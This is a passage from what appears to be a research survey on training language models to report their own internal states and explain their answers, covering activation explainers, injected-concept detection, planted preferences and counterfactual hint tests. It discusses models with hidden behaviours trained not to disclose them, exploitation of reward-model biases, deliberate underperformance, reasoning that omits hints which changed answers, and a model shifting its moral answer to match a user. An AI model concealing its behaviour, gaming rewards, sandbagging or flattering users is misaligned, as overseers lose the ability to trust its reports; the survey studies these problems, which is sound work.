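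Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ. The advantage may be fragile, and they note that an earlier study of hints found none with a different pair of models. Alternatively, a broad task may need more data, because both models must learn how the target usually behaves before private information can help. Either way, Qwen's 25-point advantage in predicting the effect of a hint shouldn't be taken as typical. Mayne and colleagues found an advantage of only a few percentage points for models' own explanations across five model families.

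Some of the disagreement is about what self-reports should be compared with. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states a more modest hypothesis, that a suitably prompted model can access internal information that its outward behaviour alone doesn't reliably reveal. Another model's success when given the activations doesn't contradict this hypothesis. The modest version may be enough for an overseer. An accurate account from a sibling model is still useful, though it isn't a self-report.

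### In what sense the model explains itself

"Self-explanation" is a loose term here, even when the explainer starts as a copy of the target. Fine-tuning changes the explainer but not the target, so by the end the explainer is describing the model it used to be. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense, but they think explaining existing models is more useful than insisting on that sense. A fixed target also keeps the labels true throughout training. If the trained model replaced the target, the labels could go out of date, although *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that a model can come to describe its own changed behaviour better than the behaviour its labels came from.

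This set-up also differs from a reasoning timeline because the researchers chose an activation and gave it to the explainer. A model reporting on its own reasoning would have to find the relevant activations itself, among thousands, after it had already answered, and these experiments don't test whether it can. Singh and colleagues add that fine-tuning may give a model a new mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general ability it already had.

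Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, avoided changing the model at all. They froze it and trained only a small adapter that adjusts an activation h before inserting it into a prompt that asks what it means:

f(h) = αh + b

The number α rescales the activation, and the vector b shifts it. For Llama 3.1 8B, α and b together contain 4,097 trainable numbers, compared with the model's eight billion parameters. The explainer and the target are then the same model.

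Pepper and colleagues scored each description by having a model write text that matched it and checking whether the feature became active. On Llama 3.3 70B, a slightly larger adapter scored 69.7%, compared with 48.1% for the untrained method. But in the smaller model, about 85% of the improvement in the loss on held-out examples came from b, which is the same for every activation and so can't contain information about any particular one. When they applied the adapter to an empty vector, the model produced generic descriptions in the style of the training labels. The training therefore seems to have mostly taught the model what kind of answer to give. That may be good news, since it would mean that the model could already read much of the content and mainly needed to learn the format. They didn't test whether another model could learn to do the same.

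### What the labels inherit

An automatic label is one model's guess about what a feature does, and some guesses are poor. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero. They blamed the original label in 43.5% of cases and the judge in 11%. Another 18% involved features that were active so rarely that there was little evidence of what they did. Only about 28% were explainer errors with no other identified cause. One poor label described technical terms about computation, but the feature responded to phrases such as "rather than" and "not", which the explainer correctly described as expressing a contrast.

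Pepper and colleagues also found that a model can do better than the labels it learned from. In their test, the adapter scored 69.7%, while its training labels scored 50.0%. They compare this to fitting a line through noisy measurements, where the line can be more accurate than the individual points. One label in their data, about completing a code snippet, was shared by 51 features and scored 2% on the feature they examined. The adapter's description of that feature, which mentioned event listeners and callback functions, scored 100%.

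Training an explainer on many labels can average out random errors, but not errors that all the labels share. If the labelling model always describes features by topic and never by their role in a calculation, the explainer will too. The tests might not reveal this bias, because Li and colleagues also trained their simulator on Neuronpedia labels.

An explainer can also fill gaps from its own general knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined questions that earlier researchers had used to test descriptions of activations, such as which currency a country uses. A version of Llama trained to read activations answered 64% correctly, and so did ordinary Llama given only the text. When the explainer and the target knew different facts, the descriptions often reflected the explainer's knowledge rather than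 the target's. In the capital-cities task, an explainer that recognises Rome in the patched activation can similarly supply "Italy" from its own knowledge. A test would need to include facts that the target gets wrong to show that the explainer is describing the target.

Patching labels are more reliable because they record what happened in an experiment, but people can misread them. A patch that changes nothing doesn't prove that the token was irrelevant, so a model trained on these labels could learn to say that a step didn't matter when it merely had a backup.

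### What an ordered report would need

Each sentence in these experiments describes one feature or one intervention. A timeline also needs labels for intermediate results, the links between them and their order.

Pepper and colleagues' work suggests where the first kind might come from. They gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts such as "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", which the model completed with "Athens" without mentioning Plato. They then used a trained adapter to generate ten descriptions of the activations at every layer and token. Across 500 such questions, at least one description named the unstated intermediate answer in 91% of cases, compared with 56% without the adapter. The resulting map of layers and tokens could supply a label such as "Plato became readable here". The label would be noisy, though, because even in cases where the intermediate answer was found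 both with and without the adapter, only about 4% of the adapter's descriptions named it.

A label that says "first Plato, then Athens" would need more evidence:

- **Use:** replacing Plato's representation with another author's should change the city.
- **Origin:** replacing *The Republic* with another book should change the author.
- **Order:** the author should affect the answer before the city is settled, and the label must allow for steps that run in parallel, like the two routes for 36 + 59.

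Descriptions of activations rarely supply such links. Karvonen and colleagues looked at 479 cases in which changing part of a prompt changed a model's behaviour. A tool that describes activations in words made the connection explicit in only three. The links would therefore have to come from interventions, which quickly require a lot of compute. A prompt of 20 tokens, with the layers grouped into four blocks, allows 80 single patches. Detecting backups requires patching two places at once, which gives 3,160 possible pairs.

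When a model writes out its reasoning, the labels would also have to indicate which sentences mattered and when the answer became fixed. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that probes on one model's activations can predict which reasoning steps are important for another model. This could make such labels easier to produce, but it also means a model could predict them correctly without any special knowledge of itself.

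Li hopes that a model trained on several kinds of question will learn to combine them, so that nobody has to label every complete sequence. But Li lists this as an open problem, along with the simpler question of whether training on feature descriptions helps a model predict the results of patching. Li also doubts that ordinary training will ever teach models to say where in the network something happened. A modest first experiment would be to train a model on single patches, ask it which of two intermediate results affected the answer first, and check its reply with patches left out of its training.

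## Training models to report states that experimenters planted

Labels from interpretability tools are partly guesses about what a model's activations mean. Researchers can avoid this guesswork by putting a state into the model themselves. If they add the pattern for "London" to the model's activations and then ask the model what they added, they know the right answer is "London". They can repeat this with hundreds of concepts to produce as many training examples as they need.

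Researchers have planted preferences that guide a model's choices, habits such as adding spelling mistakes, and brief disturbances in its activations. Models can learn to report all of these to some extent. It is less clear whether the training helps them report states that nobody planted. It is also unclear whether the models observe their own processing or repeat facts about themselves that they learned in training.

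### Naming an injected concept

Untrained models sometimes detect an injected concept without being able to name it. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to both detect and name injected concepts. They computed each concept's pattern by subtraction, much as Lederman and Mahowald did, and added it only at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the layers.

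In half of the training examples on this task, the model had to report the injection and name the concept. In the rest, the prompt suggested the wrong concept, the researchers injected random noise, or they injected nothing. The table gives the results for five of the models on 121 concepts left out of training:

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after | Named the right concept after |
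|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

In this test, none of the trained models reported an injection when nothing had been injected, but Gemma falsely reported one 4% to 6% of the time in a separate test that varied the injected token.

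These reports must depend on something that happens while the model is running, rather than on a stored fact, because the injected concept changes from one trial to the next. In Gemma, the patterns for different concepts gradually turned towards one shared direction over the later layers. When Rivera and Africa calculated the end result of this process and put it straight into the last layer, the model was as likely to report an injection as it was after an ordinary injection (a probability of 0.503 against 0.502). Putting the original pattern there gave a probability of only 0.326.

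However, the models learned a quite specific skill. When Rivera and Africa computed concept patterns by other methods, Gemma detected 64% to 96% of those that pointed in roughly the same direction as the training patterns, but at most 9% of those that didn't. Some of this is by design, because they had trained Gemma to ignore random noise. But there is no particular reason to expect a change of mind in ordinary reasoning to point in the direction that the training covered.

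Training also cut Gemma's score on a set of school maths problems from 82.8% to 13.0%. Using the added weights at 90% strength kept detection intact but raised the score to only 33.2%. A model that has lost this much arithmetic ability is not really the model whose reasoning people wanted to learn about. Detecting injected patterns also didn't protect the models from their influence. When the researchers injected patterns that favoured a particular wrong answer to a factual question, five trained models gave that answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than their untrained versions. This is partly because strong injections made the untrained models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent.

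### Locating a disturbance in a text

A model may say "yes, I detect an injected thought" only because injections make it more likely to answer yes to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by comparing two kinds of question under the same injections. One kind asked whether the model detected an injected thought. The answer to the other kind was obviously no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the injections pushed the model towards "yes" almost equally on both kinds (a correlation of 0.999).

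The researchers conclude that yes-or-no tests don't work for small models, though Lindsey had found no such bias in much larger ones. Genuine detection would make "yes" more likely only on the question about the injection, so an appendix to the same paper is wrong to treat the correlation as evidence of it. Rivera and Africa's results are less vulnerable to this bias, since Gemma correctly rejected 94% of noise injections, but that control wouldn't detect a bias that only concept patterns trigger.

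The IFT researchers therefore replaced the yes-or-no question with one about location. They show the model ten numbered sentences, inject a pattern while it processes one of them, and ask for the number of that sentence. Each sentence is the target in turn while the text stays the same, so neither the wording nor a bias toward a particular number can raise accuracy above the 10% expected from guessing.

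A timeline needs this ability because a claim like "I settled on my answer at sentence 6" includes both what happened and where. The location test checks the location separately, in a case where researchers know the truth. However, it covers only the order along the text, not the order through the layers, and it involves one event, whereas a timeline has to place several.

The researchers trained the models on the correct sentence numbers while varying the concept, the strength and the layer of the injection. They also tested a task they hadn't trained, in which both of two sentences receive an injection and the model must say which was stronger. They swap the strengths and score both versions, so a model that always gives the same number gets exactly 50%. These are averages over all the layers and strengths tested:

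| Model | Locating, before | Locating, after | Comparing strength, before | Comparing strength, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% | 30.2% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

The improvement in locating injections is large for the smallest model. It depended on varying the layer and on injecting concepts. Training with injections at one fixed layer gave only 28.2%, and training with random noise instead of concepts gave 14.9%.

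The evidence that the skill carried over to comparing strengths is weak. The researchers report a rise from 30.2% to 52.2%, but the 52.2% is barely better than guessing and comes from a different version of the training, in which the model also learned to name the concept. The untrained model had chosen the weaker injection more often than the stronger one, and most of the gain came from the model no longer doing so. The small model's score rose more at the best combination of layer and strengths, from 49.9% to 100%, but the researchers picked that combination after seeing the results, and the two larger models had reached 100% at their best settings before any training.

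The larger models can do much better than their low averages suggest. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), which introduced this version of the test, found that models without any training reached up to 88% accuracy in choosing among ten sentences when the injection was at an early layer and of moderate strength.

The prompt in the IFT training also begins the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", so the model never has to detect whether a thought was injected. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten token positions or nowhere, and asked the model to give the position or answer that nothing had happened. In three model families, a small group of attention components in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a change, and another group in a later layer helped select the position.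 Training a model to locate a disturbance it has been told about may therefore do little to improve its ability to detect one.

Locating may also be an easy task that says little about access to anything else. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared a model's answers with those of a simple probe. They used OLMo 3 32B, whose developers published copies from many stages of its training, and gave it nine sentences, so guessing scores 11.1%. With an injection at the first layer, four times the size of a typical activation, the results were:

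| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Even when the model's weights were still random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. In other random networks, a trace of the injection was still readable 256 tokens after the list of sentences. An untrained network has no self-knowledge, so its structure alone must carry forward some information about the injection's location. Rubin and colleagues' result suggests that a model can pass the test by picking up a trace near the surface, although they don't show that the model uses the same information as the probe. An intermediate result in real reasoning is unlikely to leave as large a trace. Moving the injection from the first layer to the seventh cut the released model's accuracy from 89.6% to 37.7%.

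### Planted preferences

A preference lasts longer than an injection and affects many decisions, so it is closer to the reasons people want a model to report. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted preferences in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by training them to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. Each pair of options differed on five attributes, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for every attribute. The character chose the option with the higher score:

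score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

Here x is the value of an attribute on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is its weight. In an invented example with two attributes, Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −40. A flat with values of 0.9 and 0.5 scores 72 − 20 = 52, and one with 0.4 and 0.1 scores 32 − 4 = 28, so Macbeth chooses the first.

The models trained on 50 such choices for each character and never saw the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights the models were actually using. These correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute, and the reports correlated with the weights in use at 0.54 and 0.50. The planted weights were random, so the models could not have guessed them from common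 sense. The original models, without the planted preferences, gave reports that correlated with the weights in use at only 0.10 and −0.01.

The researchers then trained the models on 50 examples of correct reports, one for each of 50 characters, and tested them on the other 50 characters. They repeated this with the two halves swapped and averaged the results. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, not far below 0.80, the highest figure the researchers know of for people describing their own choices. A correlation of 0.75 still leaves over 40% of the variation in the weights unexplained.

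### Introspection adapters

Developers most want to know about habits they didn't intend a model to learn. To train models to report such habits, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, built a training set from 682 altered copies of existing models, mostly Llama 3.3 70B. Each copy had a known behaviour, such as downplaying fire risks, always choosing the cheapest home, or adding mistakes when asked to fix spelling.

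They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights that they could attach to any of the copies. Its task was to make each copy describe its own behaviour. If M is the original model, Δᵢ the change that gives copy i its behaviour, and A the adapter, the training minimises the average of

−log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)

where x is a general question, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics, and y is the correct description. Only A changes during this training. Because the same adapter and much the same questions have to produce a different answer for each copy, the adapter can't simply memorise one description. The information about which behaviour to report has to come from Δᵢ.

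Adapters trained this way still produced reports of made-up behaviours, so Shenoy and colleagues added a second training stage. They generated reports from copies left out of the first stage, had another model score the reports for accuracy, and trained the adapter to prefer accurate reports to inaccurate ones.

They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were further trained not to disclose them. An AI investigator with access to the adapter identified the behaviour in 59% of its attempts, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. An attempt succeeded if any of ten guesses was right. They also tested the adapter on a model that had learned to exploit the biases of the reward model that scored it. With the adapter, this model reported 16 of 52 such behaviours, compared with 2 without it. But it never reported the goal behind them, which was to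 score well with the reward model. That would be a serious omission in a timeline, which has to give causes as well as behaviour.

The adapter's reports also include many false alarms. It reported some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of its responses on models that deliberately underperform in tests, but also in 15.8% of responses from AuditBench models without that behaviour. On the original model, many of the behaviours it reported came from its own training set and were absent from the model.

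The adapter seems to bring out information that the copies already hold. In a smaller model, adding one fixed vector at a single layer made correct descriptions 2.38 times as common as they were without an adapter. The vector is the same for every copy, so it can't contain the descriptions. Shenoy and colleagues call the result "faithful introspection" in their conference abstract, but in the full paper they leave open whether the models introspect in a strict sense.

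### From planted to natural states

The most encouraging evidence that such training also improves reports of states nobody planted comes from Plunkett and colleagues. They introduced 100 new characters for whom they had planted no weights, so the models relied on their existing ideas about, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. Training the models to report planted weights raised the correlation between reported and actual weights for these characters from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini.

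This shows more than the planted cases alone could, but there is a more mundane explanation. Common sense helps with these characters, since a model can guess that most buyers want a larger flat. The training may also have taught the models how to use the scale, for example that a negative number means preferring less of something, which would raise the correlation without improving their knowledge of the weights. A comparison with another model given the same report training would help settle this.

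Shenoy and colleagues normally add a behaviour after choosing the model on which they train the adapter, so the adapter might learn to report whatever is new. To check, they started with a model that already had a hidden behaviour and trained an adapter on altered copies of that model, without asking about the original behaviour. They tried this with two behaviours, which the adapter reported 8% and 10% of the time. The rates were 22% and 26% when they added the same behaviours later, and zero without an adapter. Some of the ability therefore carries over to behaviours that were present from the start, though researchers had planted these too.

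For momentary states, the step from planted to natural cases is mostly untested. The IFT researchers list natural cases, such as internal conflict over an ambiguous prompt, as an open question. An injected concept is unusually easy to notice because it is strong and unrelated to the text, whereas a "sum near 92" during an addition problem is part of the model's normal work and fits the context. A fair test would train a model on injections and then ask it about intermediate results that patching has already confirmed, such as the 21 and 42 in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7.

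### Reciting a fact or monitoring a process

Fine-tuning might plant a preference and, as a side effect, also plant a description of it. The model could then report its preference correctly without looking at how it decides. Morris and Plunkett, in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing* (2025), call this causal bypassing. The two possibilities are:

- **Monitoring:** the training creates the preference, and the preference causes the report.
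- **Bypassing:** the training creates the preference and separately causes the report.

Plunkett and colleagues concede that they didn't test which of these happened. Singh and colleagues say the same about their study, and add that it concerns stable traits, not the computation in any single forward pass. Lindsey is more optimistic about this kind of self-knowledge. He cites an experiment in which researchers made a model risk-seeking only by adding a vector, and the model could still describe itself as risk-seeking. He thinks this suggests that the self-description comes partly from introspection. But the vector could have produced the choices and the self-description separately, which would again be bypassing.

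A stored description can still be useful for learning a model's general tendencies. Morris and Plunkett worry that it may fail in new situations, because training can't supply a fact about every context in advance. This problem is worse for a timeline, since the steps and their order change with every question.

The case that injection experiments rule out bypassing is stronger. Morris and Plunkett first argued that Lindsey's tests did so, because a pattern for capital letters has no obvious way to make a model say that something was injected. A commenter used an analogy to disagree. Suppose you are writing a play about a neuroscientist who stimulates a patient's brain, and someone bets you that you can't work in the word "aardvark". You might have the patient say "yes, I see an aardvark", though nobody saw anything. Similarly, an injection could make a model say yes because that lets it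 mention the injected concept.

Lindsey then removed this reason to say yes by changing the prompt so that a model that detected nothing could talk about any concept, and got similar results. The commenter accepted this as decent but not conclusive evidence. The objection applies much more to naming the concept than to detecting it, which affects Rivera and Africa's identification scores. It applies less to locating a sentence, since a pattern for "volcanoes" doesn't make a model more likely to answer "4".

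*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* comes closest to testing the two explanations for preferences. The researchers planted preferences in Qwen3 models in the same way, training only on choices. After 1,000 training steps, a 32-billion-parameter model's choices correlated with the planted weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. So a model can follow a preference long before it can describe it accurately. Models of all five sizes compared learned to choose well, but only the largest began to report accurately, and two smaller ones tended to report the reverse of the truth.

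They then asked whether choices and reports used the same weights. They trained small adapters, each on the preferences of one new character, on top of either the early or the late version of the model. This gave 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose equally well, but only one reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much every part of the adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, and measured how similar the two sets of estimates were. The similarity averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing relied most on layer 38 in the accurate models and on layer 49 in the others.

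An intervention supported these estimates. The researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share. A plausible explanation is that a model can report a preference when training stores it in layers early enough for the model's existing ability to describe things to draw on it. In a 14-billion-parameter model that normally reported badly, restricting the training to the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers made the reports much better.

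The method distinguishes groups of models better than individual models, because the groups' scores overlap. The researchers suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives true reports for unrelated reasons. Shared weights also don't show that a model monitors its choices. The model could store something like "Macbeth likes high ceilings" and use it both when choosing and when reporting. The report would then have the same source as the choice, but the model wouldn't be observing the choice as it happened.

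To separate these cases, an experimenter would have to change the decision process after training without changing any stored description. Suppose Macbeth's weight for ceiling height is 80. The experimenter finds the point where ceiling height affects the comparison between two flats and reverses that effect, so that the model favours low ceilings. The model considers the flats without writing down its choice. The experimenter then stops the intervention, leaving only its traces in the activations for earlier tokens, and asks the model how heavily it weighted ceiling height.

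A model that recites will still report about 80, whereas one that monitors its decision should report about −80. The intervention has to come after the model retrieves any stored preference, or both kinds of report would change. A control intervention of the same size that doesn't affect the choice should not change the report. Morris and Plunkett warn that any such test is only as reliable as the intervention is precise, and current tools may not be precise enough to reverse one preference without disturbing anything else.

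## Training models to say what would have changed their answer

A prompt is much easier to change precisely than an activation, because researchers can delete one sentence without altering the rest. Comparing the model's answers with and without that sentence shows whether it affected the answer. Researchers can easily collect these results and use them as training labels.

A counterfactual explanation states how the answer would change if a given part of the input changed. To make a training example, researchers take a question x that contains a cue C, such as "Hint: A", and run the model on x and on x∖C, the same question without the cue. If f(x) is the model's answer, the correct explanation is:

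- "would change to f(x∖C)" if f(x) ≠ f(x∖C)
- "would not change" otherwise

They then show the model the original question, ask what would happen without the cue, and fine-tune it to give the correct explanation. Li, Guo and colleagues used the same kind of label for their hint questions.

Models sometimes answer the same prompt differently, so comparing one response to each version of a prompt can mislead. For their test questions, Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 responses to each version. They counted an edit as having an effect if it changed how often a behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change was at most 15 points. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a script and said in 26 of 30 responses that the function call randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when it actually returns values from 2 to 11. When the parameters were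 named "a" and "b" instead of "max" and "min", it made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. The correct answer to "would renaming the parameters change your description?" is therefore yes.

### Hints as a test of written reasoning

Researchers used hints to test models' explanations before they used them in training. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The features changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their written reasoning.

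Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, repeated the test on models trained to reason at length. They added a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D" and kept the cases where the model switched to the suggested answer. A second model judged whether the reasoning stated that the cue had changed the answer. Merely repeating the professor's opinion didn't count. DeepSeek-R1 passed in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which was built from the same base model. Rates were lower with other cues. The three reasoning models passed in 17% to 35% of cases when a black square marked the suggested option, and every model scored close to zero when a user asked "Are you sure?"

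*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that another 2025 study, by Chen and colleagues, used six kinds of hint and found lower rates, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open reasoning models, which acknowledged 39.7% to 89.9% of the hints that had changed their answers. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who reads only the answer would miss most of them. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models or studies mean little.

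These rates cover only cases where the hint changed the answer. A model that always said the hint changed its answer would score 100%, even though many of its explanations would be false. Training labels avoid this problem if they also cover cases where the hint made no difference.

### Old labels and a model that has changed

Counterfactual labels can also go out of date as fine-tuning changes the model. *Introspective Coupling* tested what happens in this situation. The researchers trained a model M on explanations of its original version, M₀, with a loss in two parts:

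L = 𝔼[−log p_M(e | q)] + λ · 𝔼[KL(p_M₀(y | x) ‖ p_M(y | x))]

The first part trains the model to answer a question q about itself with the explanation e, which describes M₀. The second part, called regularization, penalises the model for answering ordinary questions x differently from M₀. The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every answer y the same probability, and grows as their probabilities differ more. λ sets the penalty's strength and was 1 in the main experiments.

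The penalty reduces the change in behaviour but doesn't prevent it. In the paper's illustration, the original model answers A when the prompt contains a hint and B when it doesn't, so the label is that removing the hint would change the answer from A to B. During training, the model starts answering B with or without the hint. It then reports that its answer would remain B, which contradicts the label but correctly describes its current behaviour. A model that had only learned to imitate its labels would still report that its answer would change.

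The researchers tested this on Qwen3-8B in three tasks:

- **Hints:** multiple-choice questions with a planted hint.
- **Moral judgements:** stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The cue was a system prompt that framed the story.
- **Refusals:** harmful and harmless requests. The cue was a system prompt that described the user, for example as a sex-education teacher.

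When the old and current behaviour required different explanations, the trained model's explanation favoured its current behaviour in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Across all the hint questions, its explanations matched its current behaviour 88% of the time and the behaviour behind its labels 78.5% of the time. The researchers call this closer match with current behaviour introspective coupling. The untrained model, given only a few examples in its prompt, explained itself correctly in 14% to 18% of cases.

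Regularization was essential. Without it, the model's behaviour changed much more, and its explanations described the original model better than the current one.

To test whether the new behaviour was simply easier to describe, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on explanations of that behaviour. The copy matched those explanations 78.5% of the time, compared with 88% for the changed model explaining itself. The changed model therefore explained its own behaviour better than an almost identical model trained directly on that behaviour.

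### Does the explanation reuse the computation behind the answer?

The researchers used activation patching to look for a mechanism. They took pairs of prompts with the same hint but different outcomes, copied activations from one prompt to the other, and measured how far each copy shifted the model's answer and its explanation. Across the layers and tokens they patched, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without regularization and about 0.20 in the original model. The high correlation suggests that the explanation reuses part of the computation behind the answer.

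However, the 0.89 is for the model's answer with the hint present, whereas the explanation has to describe what the model would answer without the hint. When the researchers compared explanations with the answer given without the hint, they found a clear correlation in only one direction of patching. They can't explain the asymmetry, though this test was noisier.

The results are also consistent with the model answering the question again. The prompt that asks for an explanation contains the original question, so the model can work out what it would answer without the hint. Its explanations would then automatically reflect any change in its behaviour, without requiring any record of how it reached its earlier answer.

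### When coupling appears

The researchers' main hypothesis is that coupling depends on labels staying mostly true of the model throughout training. To test it, they generated new labels from the model's current behaviour at every step and deliberately made some of them wrong. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels were right. At 60% or below, the model's explanations became poor descriptions of both its old and current behaviour.

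Their experiments with the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, count against this hypothesis. A higher rate moved the model further from the behaviour behind its labels, so coupling should have weakened. Instead, the advantage for current behaviour grew, even though the explanations became less accurate overall. At the lowest rate there was no advantage. The researchers acknowledge this conflict and leave it as an open problem.

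The 70% threshold may depend on the learning rate. The experiment that produced it used five times the usual rate, because at the usual rate even many wrong labels did little damage. In another experiment at the usual rate, the researchers replaced all of Qwen's labels with labels from Llama 3.1 8B. The two sets agreed on only 53% of examples, well below the threshold, yet Qwen still described its own behaviour better than that of either original model. However, its accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%.

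Coupling also disappeared when the researchers trained a small adapter instead of the whole model. An adapter's rank limits how complex a change it can make, and coupling appeared only at ranks of 96 and above. Karvonen and colleagues used a rank of 64, so the result may not hold for much of the work that trains adapters to save compute.

A model's explanations can keep up with changes that other training makes to its answers, which is the most useful finding for a model that developers keep updating. The researchers taught Qwen to answer nonsense science questions while training it to explain its ordinary answers to questions with hints. They never trained it to explain its answers to the nonsense questions, but it explained them correctly 90.5% of the time. A model without the nonsense training predicted those answers no better than chance. Explanations also kept up with smaller changes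 caused by training on chat data, empathetic dialogue, web text and examples of refusals.

The training can't teach a model to report a kind of change that never appears in the labels. Removing a system prompt almost never made the original model start refusing, so the trained model never learned to report that effect. This could be a serious gap if an update made the model start refusing when the system prompt is removed.

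### Detecting an influence and mentioning it

A model can learn to answer a direct question about a cue and still leave the cue out when it explains its answer. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted words into questions and recorded whether the model's answer changed. For example, if "Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report" becomes "Jordan secretly stayed late", a model might change its answer about Jordan's motive from being helpful to taking credit.

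Cheah and colleagues fine-tuned two eight-billion-parameter models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The correlation between these replies and the truth rose from −0.013 to 0.537 for Llama 3.1 and from 0.110 to 0.552 for Qwen3. But when asked to explain their decisions, the models rarely mentioned the words they could identify as influential. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the models for mentioning a word only when it had influenced their answer raised the correlation between influence and mention to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen.

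These results call for some caution. For a second kind of cue, a suggested answer, the paper reports identical scores for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in both models, which seems unlikely for two different tasks. Cheah and colleagues calculated the influence labels before training and never updated them. They warn that the models' decisions may have moved towards the old labels, which would raise the score without improving disclosure. They are also inconsistent about whether they scored the models against their current decisions or their original ones.

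The difference between detecting and mentioning matters for a timeline because a user can't ask about every sentence in a prompt. The report has to include the important ones without the user asking.

### Training the reasoning to predict other answers

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train the chain of thought itself. They start from the idea behind the tests by Mayne and colleagues, that a faithful explanation should help someone predict the model's answers to altered questions. Each round of training has five steps:

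1. Add a cue to a question, and keep the version without the cue as the altered question.
2. Run the model on both versions.
3. Show a second model, the simulator, the reasoning and answer for the cued question, and have it predict the answer to the altered one.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the original model rewrite its reasoning to state the cue's influence correctly, with up to ten attempts.
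5. Train the model towards reasoning that led to correct predictions and away from reasoning that didn't.

Apart from a small constant for numerical stability, the loss for one example is

L = −R · log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − λR · log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x))

Here r⁺ and y⁺ are the reasoning and answer to imitate, r⁻ and y⁻ are the ones to avoid, and λ is 0.4. The weight R depends on whether seeing the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with seeing only the answer.

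Hase and Potts score the result with the geometric mean of how often the simulator detects a cue that mattered and how often it correctly finds that a cue didn't matter. A model that always attributes its answer to the cue scores zero. On general knowledge questions, training raised the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by about 35 points. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, detection rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. A simulator given only the answers didn't improve, so the gain came from the reasoning text. The model also did well on cues that weren't in its training.

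In one example, a user ate a doughnut that her husband had said he was saving, asked whether this was morally unacceptable, and added that she thought the answer was no. Before training, the model noted her opinion but presented "no" as its own moral judgement. After training, it still answered "no", but first it argued that eating the doughnut was unacceptable and wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The training is meant to make the model's deference visible, not to reduce it.

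The improvement was much smaller outside this setting. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. Hase and Potts also trained models on questions altered in more varied ways, such as asking for the "least" instead of the "most". The simulator's accuracy rose by about two points, and on two of the four datasets the gain came from more consistent answers rather than better reasoning. Neither kind of training carried over to the other kind of question.

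### Other questions and other styles of explanation

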